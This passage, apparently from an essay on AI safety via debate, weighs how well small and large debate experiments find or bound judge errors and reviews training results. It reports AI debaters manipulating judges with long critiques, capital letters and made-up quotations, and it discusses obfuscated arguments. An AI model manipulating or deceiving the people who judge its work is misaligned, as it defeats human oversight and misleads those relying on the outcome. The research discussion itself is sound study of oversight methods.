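Barnes's standard is better suited to finding failures. Suppose debate raises judges' accuracy from 70% to 75% over several thousand short debates. The improvement may be statistically beyond doubt, but the judges are still wrong a quarter of the time, and nobody has looked closely enough at the errors to know whether obfuscated arguments caused them. If an honest expert loses even two or three of 20 careful debates, researchers can study each loss and find out what went wrong.

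The standard is less useful for proving that debate is safe. Twenty debates without an error would still be compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the error rate is below 1% would take about 300 debates without an error. Careful experiments on that scale with trained human judges would be very expensive, so researchers would probably have to use small, careful studies to find failures and larger ones to measure how often they happen.

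DeepMind's researchers were more than 99% confident that debate had the higher peak accuracy, but Alice's answers were still wrong about a quarter of the time. Most of those errors probably occurred because the problems were hard, since training on the true answers left an error rate of almost 23%. The comparison shows that debate improved the training signal, but not that a person could rely on the outcome of any particular debate.

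### Where this leaves the three stories for debate

The training experiments support the concern that debaters will manipulate the judge, though the manipulation was much cruder than in the strange thought experiments that worried Christiano in 2016. Critics won with long critiques, capital letters and made-up quotations. Debate made it harder for the proposer to manipulate the judge, but it also rewarded the critic for manipulating the judge. Word limits controlled the critic's manipulation in one experiment on mathematics, but nobody yet knows whether they would work on questions where the judge has less to check.

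None of these experiments tested the story about inaccessible information, which is about knowledge that debaters can't present to a judge. The experimenters already knew the answers to their questions, and the debaters could support those answers with quotations, calculations or visible parts of an image.

The case for taking obfuscated arguments seriously still rests on the human debates and logical examples from 2020. Later experiments haven't contradicted it, but they used short debates about stories and mathematics answers, where the problem was unlikely to appear.
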